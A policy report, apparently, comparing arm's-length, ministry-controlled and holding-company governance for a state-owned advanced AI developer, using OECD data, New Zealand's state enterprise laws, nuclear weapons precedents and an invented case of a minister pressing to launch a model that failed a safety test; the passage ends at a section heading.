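# Governance models for a state-owned developer of advanced AI

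## What a state-owned enterprise is and three ways to govern one

A state-owned enterprise is a company or public corporation that does economic work and that the state owns or controls. National railways, oil producers, banks and post offices are familiar examples. A state-owned developer of advanced AI is a newer kind of state-owned enterprise that builds large, general-purpose AI models. Its governance model settles who appoints its board, who may give it orders and who checks its work. Under the arm's-length model, the state owns the company and sets its mandate, but law limits ministers' power to direct its decisions. Under the ministry-controlled model, a minister and ministry officials direct the developer and answer for it. Under the holding-company model, a state-owned parent company holds the developer's shares and stands between it and ministers.

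The choice became a practical one in 2026. Saudi Arabia already owns an AI company, Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. In November 2026 the national oil company, Saudi Aramco, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain and committed about $2.6 billion in cash, while the fund kept 51% (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). In the United States, the discussion is mostly about smaller stakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). President Donald Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said of taking shares in them, "I might" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants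 the public to hold half, though no legal mechanism exists for such a transfer (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

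### How states already take part in building AI

Owning a developer is only one way for a government to get involved in AI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) identifies four approaches among programmes run by nine governments. It defines "public AI" as any government effort to build chips, cloud computing, models or applications, and excludes regulation.

Under a model called outsourced provision, the government contracts with private firms for access. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing power and models that companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly donated. India secured more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, from ten bidding companies, which own the machines and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. This approach is fast, but officials learn little about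 the technology and come to depend on a handful of suppliers.

In networked collaboration, the state pays and universities or research institutes make the decisions. Canada funds three AI institutes this way, and New York State funds a shared computing centre called Empire AI. In a public option, the government builds and runs the resource itself, alongside whatever the private sector offers. Examples include Japan's ABCI supercomputer, where public researchers and companies can buy computing time, and the Falcon language model from a government research institute in the United Arab Emirates.

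State-corporate fusion is the approach of countries whose governments already have a large presence in business through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. Sitaraman and Parek include China and the Emirates in this group. These companies can recruit and make deals abroad in ways that a government department often cannot, while the state gives them money and favorable regulation. According to Sitaraman and Parek, the drawback is that outsiders struggle to tell whether a decision serves the public or the individuals who made it.

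A state-owned AI developer could sit under either of the last two headings, depending on how commercial it is. The typology, which describes programmes as of May 2025, is useful for showing how much of the work a state does itself. It is less useful for showing who inside the state gives the instructions, which could differ sharply between two countries with the same approach. Owning a company also doesn't guarantee mastery of the technology. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) reports that Humain commissioned its Arabic-language model, humain-m3, from another AI company, MiniMax. A government that owns a company in that position may know little about how the model was trained.

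### What counts as state-owned

The usual definition of a state-owned enterprise comes from guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) gives it in full. The organisation must be an enterprise under national law, such as a joint stock company, or a corporation with its own founding statute and largely economic work. The state must own or control it, normally by holding a majority of the voting rights, directly or through other bodies, but sometimes through an equivalent degree of control by other means. Its work must also be economic, which means selling or otherwise offering in a market goods or services of a kind that a private firm could in principle offer for profit.

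Most of the American proposals do not meet this definition. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest but, by itself, almost no say in how the company is run. The same is true of the 10% of the chipmaker Intel that the government already owns. A stake of exactly half is a borderline case that would depend on the rights attached to the shares. Humain easily qualifies because a sovereign fund owns 51% of it and Aramco, the world's largest state-owned enterprise by revenue, owns the other 49%. A government laboratory that trains models for its own researchers and offers nothing on a market would not qualify, however much public money it spent.

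The definition also allows for aims other than profit. The OECD calls these public policy objectives, meaning benefits to the public that the state asks a company to deliver on top of its financial targets. For an AI developer, these might include a model that works in a minority language or computing capacity that a foreign government cannot switch off. They could also include safety, if the state lists it as an objective in writing.

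The OECD counts 126 state-owned companies among the world's 500 largest by revenue, up from 34 in 2000. Of the 126, 86 are Chinese and 91 have no publicly traded shares. The OECD regards the lack of traded shares as a handicap, because stock exchange rules and outside shareholders tend to improve how a company is run. A government that kept its AI developer off the stock market for security reasons would lose those benefits.

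### Owner, policymaker and regulator

A government that owns a company deals with it in three capacities. As owner, it appoints the board, sets targets and wants its capital looked after. As policymaker, it has plans for the whole country, such as getting hospitals to use AI or keeping up with a rival power. As regulator, it writes and enforces rules that should bind every developer equally, including its own.

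The OECD advises governments to give the jobs of owner, policymaker and regulator to different bodies. Suppose that one minister holds all three. If a safety regulator in that ministry finds the state's model unfit for release, the minister loses money as owner and a promised success as policymaker. The regulator's findings must also go through the office of that minister, who has the most reason not to want them. Rules can also favour the state's own company. Sitaraman and Parek describe members of the Emirates' ruling families who invest in AI projects and also head the agencies that guide AI regulation.

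Separation begins with identifying the ownership entity, the part of the state that votes the shares, appoints the board and sets the company's objectives. It may be a ministry, an agency or a company. It needs staff who understand the business, but 41 of the 51 jurisdictions in the OECD's data staff their ownership entities with public servants alone, which is not encouraging for AI. Public servants can be experts, but few people can both interpret a safety test on an advanced model and recognize when managers are downplaying a problem, and private laboratories pay those people very well.

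### From citizens to managers

In principle, a state-owned enterprise belongs to the citizens. They elect a legislature, the legislature holds a minister to account, the minister (or another ownership entity) appoints a board, and the board hires and supervises the managers. Economists treat each link as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and has its own interests.

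Citizens are in a weaker position than ordinary shareholders. The OECD, drawing on work by the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Mariana Pargendler, gives three reasons: citizens cannot sell an investment they dislike, they disagree about what the government should aim for, and they have weaker means of holding anyone to account. Elections are a poor way to object to the release of one AI model because they happen only every few years and cover every subject at once.

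Legislators can summon a minister, but they rely on what the ministry tells them, and members of the governing party may prefer not to ask questions. When the enterprise develops AI, the minister can often also say that the details are secret.

The relationship between minister and board can go wrong in two opposite ways. Some ministers interfere so constantly that directors stop exercising judgement and wait for instructions. Others neglect the company, or several ministries give it contradictory objectives, and the managers do as they please.

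The last link, from board to managers, may be the hardest for an AI developer. Directors meet every month or two and see summaries. The engineers who ran a test know what the model did, but the managers above them choose how to describe it, and they can report a failed test as having "some residual issues." Bad news has to pass through every level of management to reach the board, and it can upset the plans of managers at each level.

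Political capture is a failure in which those in power use the company for private, party or electoral ends instead of its public mandate. An AI developer offers unusual scope for this. Ministers could time a launch for an election campaign, or have the company train its chatbot to soften its criticism of the government. Not every political decision is capture, though. New York put the Empire AI computing centre in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, and the site also spreads the economic benefits beyond New York City. An elected government may reasonably want that. It would be capture if officials had picked the site to reward a donor and then cited hydropower as the reason.

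The other failure is the soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will cover the company's losses. The term comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who used it to explain why firms in socialist economies stayed so wasteful. Managers who expect a rescue take bad risks and put off hard choices because failure has few consequences for them. Many governments that took stakes in carmakers, banks and airlines during past crises sold them soon afterwards and, as the OECD notes, put safeguards in place to keep emergency help from becoming permanent support.

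State funding could make an AI developer more or less safe. Training advanced models costs a great deal and the returns are uncertain, so a company backed by the treasury can postpone a launch that a private rival, short of cash, might rush. But the company also depends on the treasury to fund its next supercomputer, so a minister who controls that money hardly needs a legal power to give it orders.

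### Who holds the shares and who gives the orders

The OECD has sorted 55 jurisdictions by how they organise ownership. The largest group, 53%, has a centralised or co-ordinated system, up from 41% in 2021. This group includes the 11% of jurisdictions that have one body whose only job is to act as owner, but also some quite loose arrangements. Another 27% have a dispersed system, where each ministry looks after its own companies, up from 17% in 2021. The OECD attributes that rise partly to countries abandoning good practice and partly to new countries joining the sample.

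| OECD ownership model | Jurisdictions (of 55) | Nearest governance model for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised or co-ordinated, total | 29 (53%) | See the next three rows |
| – one body acts only as owner | 6 (11%) | Holding-company if that body is a company; otherwise depends on its legal powers |
| – one body owns a large part of the portfolio, ministries the rest | 11 (20%) | Holding-company or ministry-controlled, depending on where the developer is placed |
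| – a department co-ordinates, ministries keep the formal rights | 12 (22%) | Ministry-controlled, with a second pair of eyes |
| Dual: two ministries share each company | 7 (13%) | Ministry-controlled, with two ministers |
| Twin track: separate owners for separate portfolios | 4 (7%) | Depends on the portfolio |
| Dispersed: each ministry owns its own companies | 15 (27%) | Ministry-controlled |

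The right-hand column is an approximation, and the arm's-length model has no row of its own. The OECD's categories record who holds the shares, but a company's distance from ministers depends on how far the shareholder may direct it. For example, a ministry can own every share in a developer under a statute that forbids the minister to intervene in its release decisions. The table would count that company as ministry-owned even though it operates at arm's length in practice.

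Sweden and Norway bring some order to the relationship between government and state-owned companies without a holding company. Sweden's companies answer to the Government Offices, with a ministry as the main manager, but the government acts under a mandate from Parliament and a published ownership policy. The policy makes long-term value creation the overall goal and sets out how boards are chosen. Norway's government likewise appoints board members and publishes its expectations of the companies.

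A holding company does not guarantee protection from political interference. The OECD says that such companies can in some contexts shield a business from day-to-day interference, but warns that they may be unsuitable where their own governance is open to it. Suppose that in two countries the state owns a holding company, which owns an AI developer. In one, the holding company's directors serve fixed terms and the law lets ministers act only through published votes at the annual meeting. In the other, the president can dismiss any director at any time, and so can control the developer through the holding company.

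G42, the leading AI company in the Emirates, is close to the second arrangement. It is technically private, but Sitaraman and Parek report that a state fund, Mubadala, owns a stake in it, and that G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and a younger brother of its president. The chairman's ties to the government matter more than the stake, and the share register doesn't show them.

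The state's control therefore depends on the powers it holds alongside its shares. One is ministerial direction, a formal order from a minister that the company must follow. Some statutes allow it, some forbid it, and some allow it only if the minister publishes the order. The power to appoint and dismiss directors and control of the budget matter at least as much, because both let a minister get results without issuing an order. The three models are best understood as typical combinations of these powers, and real companies mix the models.

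### Testing for safety and accountability

Every government would call its AI developer safe and accountable, so those words need criteria that an outsider could check.

A developer is safety-focused if it is able and willing to delay or stop work when tests show serious risk, even if doing so hurts it politically or financially. Its ability can be checked in its documents. Some named person or body must have the authority to halt a release, must receive the test results before the decision, and must be hard to remove for using that authority. The company must also have enough money to survive the delay. Willingness is harder to establish in advance. The best evidence is that the company has held something back before and was hurt by doing so. A developer that has never faced such a choice has not shown that it is willing, however good its written policy.

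A developer is accountable if it must disclose and explain its decisions to a body that can impose consequences. Publishing a report that nobody can act on is not enough, and neither is answering to a committee that can punish the developer but has no right to see its files. The body might be a legislature, court, auditor or regulator, but it cannot be the minister who made the decision.

An enterprise can have one of these qualities without the other. A board of independent scientists might block every dangerous release without explaining its decisions to anyone. A minister might overrule the scientists, announce the decision in parliament and lose office over the consequences. The minister would have been held accountable, but that would not help the people the model had already harmed.

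### The release case

This report uses one invented case to compare the governance models. A state-owned developer has finished a new AI model, but it has failed a safety test. The engineers need ten weeks to fix the fault, and nobody disputes the test result or their estimate. The minister wants to launch the model at an international summit the government is hosting in three weeks, seven weeks before the fix will be ready.

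The minister may be acting in good faith. The summit may bring in investment, a rival country may be about to announce something similar, and ministers often hear warnings from cautious experts that turn out to be unfounded. A compromise may also be available, such as a closed demonstration on stage with no public access. Governance helps determine whether anyone is in a position to suggest one and be heard.

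The legal power to order the launch may belong to the minister, the holding company, the board or the chief executive. But three weeks is long enough to replace a chief executive, and someone who can do that may be able to get the launch ordered without holding the legal power.

The head of safety can object to the launch under any governance model, but can block it only if the law requires their consent or if the board will back them against the minister without being dismissed for it. An outside regulator with authority over releases could also block the launch, provided it does not report to the minister who is planning the summit.

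A written direction from the minister leaves a document with a name and a date on it. If the minister instead telephones the chairman and mentions next year's budget, the minutes will show the board weighing the risks and freely choosing to launch. An investigator would later find the test report and the board's decision, but nothing connecting either to the minister.

Legislators or a regulator can still stop a launch if they hear of a failed test in the first week, but if they hear of it from an auditor a year later, they can only assign blame. If the government classifies the test result as a matter of national security, the public may not learn of the fault until it affects them.

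## The case for keeping the developer at arm's length

A minister can sincerely promise in January that the state's AI developer will never release a model that has failed a safety test. By the week of the summit in the release case, praise for a launch is immediate and certain, while the harm from the fault is uncertain and may fall on the next government. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which a promise that made sense when a government made it no longer does when the time comes to keep it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and it became a standard argument for independent central banks. A government facing an election has a reason to cut interest rates, so people are more likely to believe a promise of low inflation if somebody else sets the rates.

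Defenders of the arm's-length model argue that if a government gives up the power to order a release, it can make a safety promise that survives elections and races with rival developers, because ministers can't break it simply by changing their minds. They also argue that engineers will report a failed test more frankly if no minister can overrule the person who reads the report, and that hospitals and foreign customers can plan around the promise. On this view, a rival government that sees the developer take its full ten weeks over a fix has a little less reason to rush out its own model, provided it believes what it sees.

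All of this depends on a law strong enough to hold back a determined minister.

### A mandate with an order of priority

New Zealand's *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986* is one of the best-known attempts to write such a law, though its drafters had post offices and power stations in mind. Under section 4, every state enterprise's principal objective is to operate as a successful business that is as profitable and efficient as comparable private companies. That objective includes being a good employer and showing social responsibility, but the company has to accommodate the community's interests only "when able to do so".

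An AI developer with that mandate would have a legal reason to launch early. A drafter would need to put safety first, perhaps by forbidding the release of any model that has failed a test the board adopted, then public services, then revenue. The order matters because a board with five equal goals can justify almost any decision by choosing the goal that suits it.

Enforcement is a weakness, because under section 21 a contract stays valid even if the company breached its mandate by signing it. If the developer in the release case had already sold early access to its model, the buyer could still insist on delivery.

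Section 5 gives the board all decisions about operations. Under section 7, ministers who want the company to do something unprofitable must make an agreement with it and pay all or part of the price. A minister who wanted an AI developer to build a model in a minority language, or prepare a special demonstration for a summit, would have to put the request in a contract that states the cost. This is useful because favours to ministers are easiest to hide when nobody has priced them.

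### Written and published directions

The finance minister and the minister responsible for the company each hold half the shares. Acting together, they can give the board binding directions only on the dividend and on the statement of corporate intent, a yearly document that sets out the company's objectives, activities and performance targets for that year and the next two. The ministers must consult the board first and put the direction in writing, and the responsible minister must lay a copy before Parliament within 12 sitting days.

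A minister who badly wanted a launch might still be able to order one. The statement of corporate intent contains performance targets, and a launch date could arguably be one. The finance minister would have to agree, and the direction would eventually become public. But New Zealand's Parliament normally sits three days a week, so 12 sitting days take at least four weeks. In the release case, members might not see the direction until a week after the summit.

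Secrecy is a smaller problem than it might seem. Section 20 lets a company leave material out of its statement of corporate intent and its reports if it could withhold that material under the country's freedom of information law. The exemption doesn't mention ministers' directions, so an AI developer could omit the details of a failed test from its annual report while a minister's order to ignore the test still went to Parliament.

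Ministers seem to use these powers sparingly. Te Ara's *State-owned Enterprises Act*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, quotes one state enterprise as saying that the government's direct powers over it are "rarely if ever used". That could mean ministers are restrained, or that they get what they want informally. They do use the powers for big changes. The New Zealand Gazette's *Electricity Industry Restructuring Directions*, from the 1999 break-up of the state electricity company, set the terms for moving assets to a new company and revoked an earlier direction. Anyone can read what the ministers ordered and when it took effect. Most countries could not offer that much information about a minister's dealings with a state company.

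### Directors whom ministers cannot easily dismiss

A board can't resist informal pressure from a minister for long if the minister can replace it. In New Zealand, the shareholding ministers appoint the directors, according to the *General principles* of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the 1986 Act's section on directors contains no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. So although the law keeps ministers out of operations, they are free to choose new people to run the enterprise.

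A later New Zealand law, the *Crown Entities Act 2004*, offers more protection, but to other kinds of public body. It groups them by how much distance they need from ministers. New Zealand's Public Service Commission explains how the rules on board terms and removal vary with that distance.

| Type of body | What a minister may order about government policy | Longest board term | Removal of a board member |
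|---|---|---|---|
| Crown agent | The body must give effect to it | 3 years | By the minister, at will |
| Autonomous Crown entity | The body must have regard to it | 3 years | By the minister, for any reason the minister thinks sufficient |
| Independent Crown entity | Nothing, unless another law allows it | 5 years | By the Governor-General, for just cause, on the minister's advice after consulting the Attorney-General |

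Just cause includes misconduct, neglect of duty and inability to do the job. Delaying a launch to fix a fault is none of these. The minister keeps some influence because no director has a right to reappointment, and one whose term ends in the month of the summit may be more willing to do what the minister wants than one with four years left. Staggered terms would reduce this influence because fewer directors would be up for reappointment at the same time.

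The 2004 Act has two other provisions that a drafter could borrow for AI. Section 113 bars ministers from directing a body in any function that Parliament has made independent by statute, and a founding law for an AI developer could put release decisions in that category. Section 109 covers orders that two ministers give jointly to groups of public bodies. These orders take effect 15 sitting days after ministers present them to Parliament, which can cancel them in the meantime. At three sitting days a week, the wait is at least five weeks, so a minister bound by the same rule could not force an AI developer to launch in three weeks.

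An arm's-length statute makes interference slower and more public, which is often enough to stop it, but a government with a majority in parliament can still amend or repeal the statute. New Zealand's single-chamber parliament can pass a bill very quickly when the government has a majority, and many other countries could do the same in an emergency.

### Money for several years

Defenders of the arm's-length model propose funding the developer for several years at once, with the money for computing and safety testing fixed in advance, so that a minister has less control over it through the budget. The 1986 Act doesn't provide this kind of funding. Its three-year statement is only a plan, and a company under the Act is expected to support itself from its own revenue.

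Research funding is a better precedent. Switzerland's parliament sets spending limits for its federal universities four years at a time, and the country's best-known public AI project depends on those universities. A developer of advanced AI would need far larger sums, and a budget that looked generous in the first year might not pay for a competitive training run in the third. The managers would then have to go back to the minister for more. Guaranteed money also weakens discipline, since managers with four years of funding can waste the first two. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee the cost of testing and waiting, so that the company never has to ask the minister for money to cover a ten-week delay, but to make it argue for each new supercomputer.

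### Norway and Sweden rely on policy and custom

Norway and Sweden keep much the same distance from their state-owned companies with less legislation devoted to it. Both are among the nine countries that told the OECD they regularly review and update their state ownership policies, while New Zealand has no overall policy of this kind. When a government publishes such a policy, the company, the opposition and the newspapers know what it has said it will and won't do as an owner, so breaking the policy is embarrassing, though legal.

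Ministries in Sweden and Norway act as ordinary shareholders. They vote at the company's general meeting, which is minuted, and leave management to the board. The meeting also elects the directors, usually for one year in Sweden and two in Norway, and can remove them sooner under ordinary company law. Employees of larger companies also choose some of the directors. An AI developer could benefit from that rule, because an engineer on the board might know a test's results before managers had summarised them.

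The Norwegian model does not give directors a fixed term with dismissal only for cause. A minister who wanted a wholly owned AI developer to launch early could call a general meeting and elect a new board. Ministers are restrained mostly by custom and by the knowledge that the other parties will hold the same shares after the next election. Milhaupt and Pargendler (2017) chose Norway as one of the eight countries compared in *Governance Challenges of Listed State-Owned Enterprises Around the World* partly because its governance of state companies is so well regarded. A government without those customs could copy Norway's policy document and get very little from it. It would need the New Zealand protections more than Norway does, but might be less likely to pass them.

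### Who can stop work on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons work is closer to advanced AI development than running a post office or power company is, because it involves more secrecy and produces things that could kill large numbers of people. Two countries have tried to keep some distance between their nuclear weapons work and the government.

The United States designs its nuclear warheads at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, laboratories that the Department of Energy owns and private contractors run. The department funds the work and sets the programme, while the contractors hire the scientists and manage the work day to day. The arrangement goes back to the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the army. It frees the laboratories from civil service pay scales and gives the government advice from scientists who are not its employees, although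 the contractors still have to consider whether their contracts will be renewed.

People at several levels can stop work. A worker who sees an immediate danger can refuse to continue. A laboratory's director can halt a whole facility, as Charles McMillan did in June 2013 when he paused work in Los Alamos's main plutonium building over weaknesses in its precautions against an accidental chain reaction. Some of that work did not resume for years. The Department of Energy can also order a halt, but it owns the laboratories and buys their work as well as writing the nuclear safety rules. The outside watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can inspect and make recommendations but cannot shut anything down.

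The directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories must report each year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, and federal law requires the secretaries of energy and defense to pass those reports to the president unaltered. A similar rule would suit an AI developer, whose head of safety could have the right to send unaltered test results to the board and perhaps to a committee of legislators.

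Britain gave up the contractor model for its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, builds and maintains the country's warheads. Until June 2021, a private consortium managed the company and held its ordinary shares. The Ministry of Defence then bought all the shares and made AWE an arm's-length public body. In *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* (2021), the ministry said the change would strengthen its relationship with the company and improve the management of the warhead programme. "Arm's length" is a relative term here, because the change brought AWE closer to ministers than it had been.

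The terms are in the UK Government's framework document, *AWE PLC* (2021). Most of the board's members must be independent, but the ministry can appoint or remove any director by written notice. A senior official outside the company controls the strategy and priorities of the warhead programme. If the company and the ministry can't settle a dispute, the ministry's top civil servant can impose a solution after considering its effect on safety. The framework has no legal force. The ministry planned to revise it by March 2022, but in May 2026 its *AWE Framework* page (2021) still listed only the original version.

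AWE's chief executive has an unusual personal duty to vote against any board proposal that would breach the company's safety obligations, and to try to prevent or change it. A chief executive who went along with a dangerous plan could not later use deference to the board as an excuse. But the chief executive must also deliver warheads on time and on budget, which is a large part of the job and can conflict with this duty.

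The strongest check on AWE is its outside regulator. AWE holds licences for two nuclear sites from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is not part of the Ministry of Defence and can order a licence holder to shut down an operation. Such an order would stand even if a minister replaced AWE's whole board. Few governments have a regulator with comparable power over AI models, so most states that copied AWE's company structure would also need to create one to have the same check.

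### Two designs from AI

The Swiss project mentioned above, Apertus, is a language model first released in September 2025. It comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a partnership of two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) names three academics as its leaders and says the centre's computing cluster has nearly 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips. One of them, Martin Jaggi, also sits on the Initiative's steering committee, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Academics make the day-to-day decisions, and the universities stand between them and the government.

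Apertus is also unusually open. Swisscom (2025), a Swiss telecoms company, notes that anyone can inspect any part of the training process and that the licence allows commercial use. In *Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that the public should have both insight into how such systems are built and influence over the process. Apertus offers a great deal of insight, but public influence is harder to see. The partners describe who builds the model in much more detail than who could block a release.

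That matters because an open release is permanent. The supercomputing centre runs a service for Swiss academics based on the newer version that Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi describe in *Apertus 1.5*. It could switch off that service but could not recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Ministers also have less reason to interfere with a modest model like Apertus than with a leading one. Its makers don't aim to compete with the budgets of the biggest AI companies, as The Decoder reported in *Swiss AI Initiative introduces an open language model*. Its independence is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a Swiss model that led the world.

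*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield posted in July 2025, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies to train the most advanced models. The partners would pool money for a pilot computing cluster in the United States, train one model, and pay for a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. Eventually most of the largest training runs might move to the partnership, because chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first.

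The US government would make the final decisions, so the developer would not be an arm's-length company in the New Zealand sense. But the partners would limit any one politician's control over it. They would expect notice and consultation, and they could leave, taking their money, engineers and chip factories with them. A president who wanted a reckless release would have to show them evidence and discuss it with them. Belfield contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose funding the US government hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

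The second part of the safety argument is that a joint project would have less need to race. The United States and its allies make almost all the most advanced chips, so Belfield expects a joint project to have a clear lead and therefore time to test. He ranks it as safer than a purely national project or a private one, but less feasible than either. These rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate.

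The partners' threat to leave is probably weaker than it looks. Negotiating an exit takes months, which is too slow to stop a bad release that can happen in an afternoon. The clusters would be on American soil, and partners who had already paid billions would be reluctant to abandon them. Belfield's own comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, whose partners mostly put up with its notorious delays and overspending. The lead may not help much either if the people in charge don't believe in it.

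### The release case at arm's length

Suppose a government has combined the best of these parts in one founding law. The mandate puts safety first. Directors serve staggered five-year terms and can be removed only for just cause. No minister may direct release decisions, and the budget covers the cost of delays.

In the first week, the head of safety reports the failed test directly to the board, in a report that nobody else may edit. The board votes to spend ten weeks on the fix. The minister, who can demand information from the company, also gets the result and is furious.

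Suppose a minister who is about to host a summit wants the developer to release a model that has failed its safety test. The minister can call the chair, but the chair has three years left in the job and next year's funding is already secure, so the call carries less weight than it would elsewhere. The minister can replace the directors only for misconduct or neglect, and would have to make the case to the Attorney-General. A formal order to release the model would be unlawful. The minister could ask Parliament to change the law, but would then have to explain publicly, just before the summit, why the government wanted to release the model despite the failed test.

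The board then offers a compromise, a closed demonstration on stage run by the company's engineers. The minister accepts because nothing better is available. The public release comes seven weeks after the summit.

Under the 1986 Act alone, the two shareholding ministers could appoint a more cooperative board in the second week, and that board could approve the launch as an ordinary operating decision. No minister would have signed a direction, so there would be nothing to lay before Parliament. For an AI developer, protecting board members from dismissal therefore matters more than the rules on written directions.

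### When the managers are the ones in a hurry

The main objection to the arm's-length model is that the impatient people may work for the company, whereas so far the minister has been the impatient one. People who run advanced AI projects have often made their careers at companies that compete to be first, and they may sincerely believe that coming second would be a disaster. If the roles in the release case were reversed, the chief executive would want to launch in three weeks to beat a rival, and the minister, alarmed by the failed test, would want to wait ten. The law that protected the safety decision would then protect the chief executive's decision to launch.

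Milhaupt and Pargendler argue that when the state is a passive owner, managers are freer to serve themselves than in a private firm, because nobody can take over the company against the state's wishes and the soft budget constraint weakens the threat of bankruptcy. They were writing about companies with some private shareholders, and a wholly state-owned developer would lack even those.

Secrecy adds to the danger. Belfield points out that it helped produce the Cold War panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", when few people could check whether the United States was really behind. A closed group of AI managers could persuade itself of a gap in the same way. Critics also complain that distance lets ministers deflect blame and does little for efficiency, but neither problem is as serious for safety as this one.

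The defenders' best reply is that a law can forbid ministers to order a release but still let them, or preferably a regulator, order a delay. An unnecessary delay wastes some weeks and some money, while a dangerous model may be impossible to recall. New Zealand's protection for independent functions would block both kinds of order, so a drafter would have to add an exception for delays. A minister could abuse that exception by holding back a chatbot that criticised the government, or by threatening a delay until the company did some unrelated favour. Requiring a published reason and an expiry date would limit such abuse.

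Defenders would also give the chief executive a personal safety duty like the one at AWE. Belfield suggests protection for whistleblowers, a culture of internal argument, and oversight by legislators and courts. These measures help only if somebody inside the company disagrees and somebody outside can understand the disagreement. Much then depends on the directors, and whether independent directors behave differently is an empirical question. The people best qualified to judge a failed safety test tend to come from the same few companies as the managers. If ministers fill the board with them and they are in as much of a hurry as the managers, they will still have legally protected five-year terms.

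## The case for putting a ministry in charge

The case for ministry control rests on the fact that voters can remove a government that releases a dangerous AI model, but not the directors of an arm's-length developer. Supporters argue that releasing a model that could help someone shut down a power grid is more like a decision about war than a product launch. Democracies leave decisions about war to elected politicians, who listen to experts but can overrule them.

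Ackerman cites a draft AI safety bill promoted by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. By his account, the bill would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Choosing such thresholds means deciding how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful technology. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to do that much harm, but they have no special authority on that decision. Congress would at least have to approve the thresholds in a bill, whereas a company can change its own release policy without asking anyone.

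A ministry can also provide classified information and cleared staff that a separate company would struggle to get. An AI developer's most valuable possession is its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the models. A company can hire guards and security engineers to protect them, but it learns what foreign spies are planning only if an intelligence service chooses to tell it. Testers also can't easily judge whether a model would help someone build a nerve agent or break into a military network without classified information. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the US Department of Defense cleared it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A ministry would have to vet its engineers too, but it could start with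 officials who already hold clearances.

The last advantage is money, and the example that supporters usually reach for is the atomic bomb.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission

In September 1942 General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. His scientists tested a bomb less than three years later. The project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its height. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so Groves built plants for several at once, a gamble that few companies could have afforded. When copper for the electromagnets ran short, the Treasury lent the army more than 14,000 tons of silver to use instead. Private firms did much of the work, including DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar,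 but the army decided what the firms built and who could know about it.

The same chain of command made it hard to object. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and some 70 other scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering it public terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Groves held on to it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. Bad news about an AI model would have to pass through a similar chain of command.

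Congress moved nuclear development to civilian control in 1947, under a new Atomic Energy Commission that owned the laboratories, the factories and the nuclear material. The president chose its five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and had to approve its weapons production every year. He could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which made the Commission slightly more independent of the White House than an ordinary ministry would be. The Commission had a strong record of getting things built. Buck, a government historian, credits it with producing advanced nuclear weapons, a nuclear-powered fleet and the beginnings of a civilian nuclear industry over its 28 years.

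The Atomic Energy Commission's record on safety is less impressive. A 1954 law required it to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it, while the Commission went on making weapons. Its regulators had to keep people safe without holding back the industry's growth. *Our History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulating, describes this as a difficult goal. By the 1960s, according to EBSCO's reference entry on the Commission, critics were complaining that its rules on reactor siting and environmental protection were too weak.

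Congress oversaw all this through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and *Controlling the atom*, a history of the early years, counts the committee among the groups that shaped the safety rules. The committee's members were often nuclear enthusiasts themselves. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, pressed for more attention to reactor safety in the early 1970s and lost his job in 1973. He later recalled Chet Holifield, a leading member of the committee, telling him that if he was worried about reactors, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

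President Ford signed the law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974. The law divided its work between a Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a research agency, which both opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The reform separated promotion from regulation for commercial reactors, but it left the weapons laboratories and factories outside the new regulator's authority. A government that copied this reform exactly for AI would have a strong regulator for private companies and nothing comparable for its own developer.

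### How a minister gets things done

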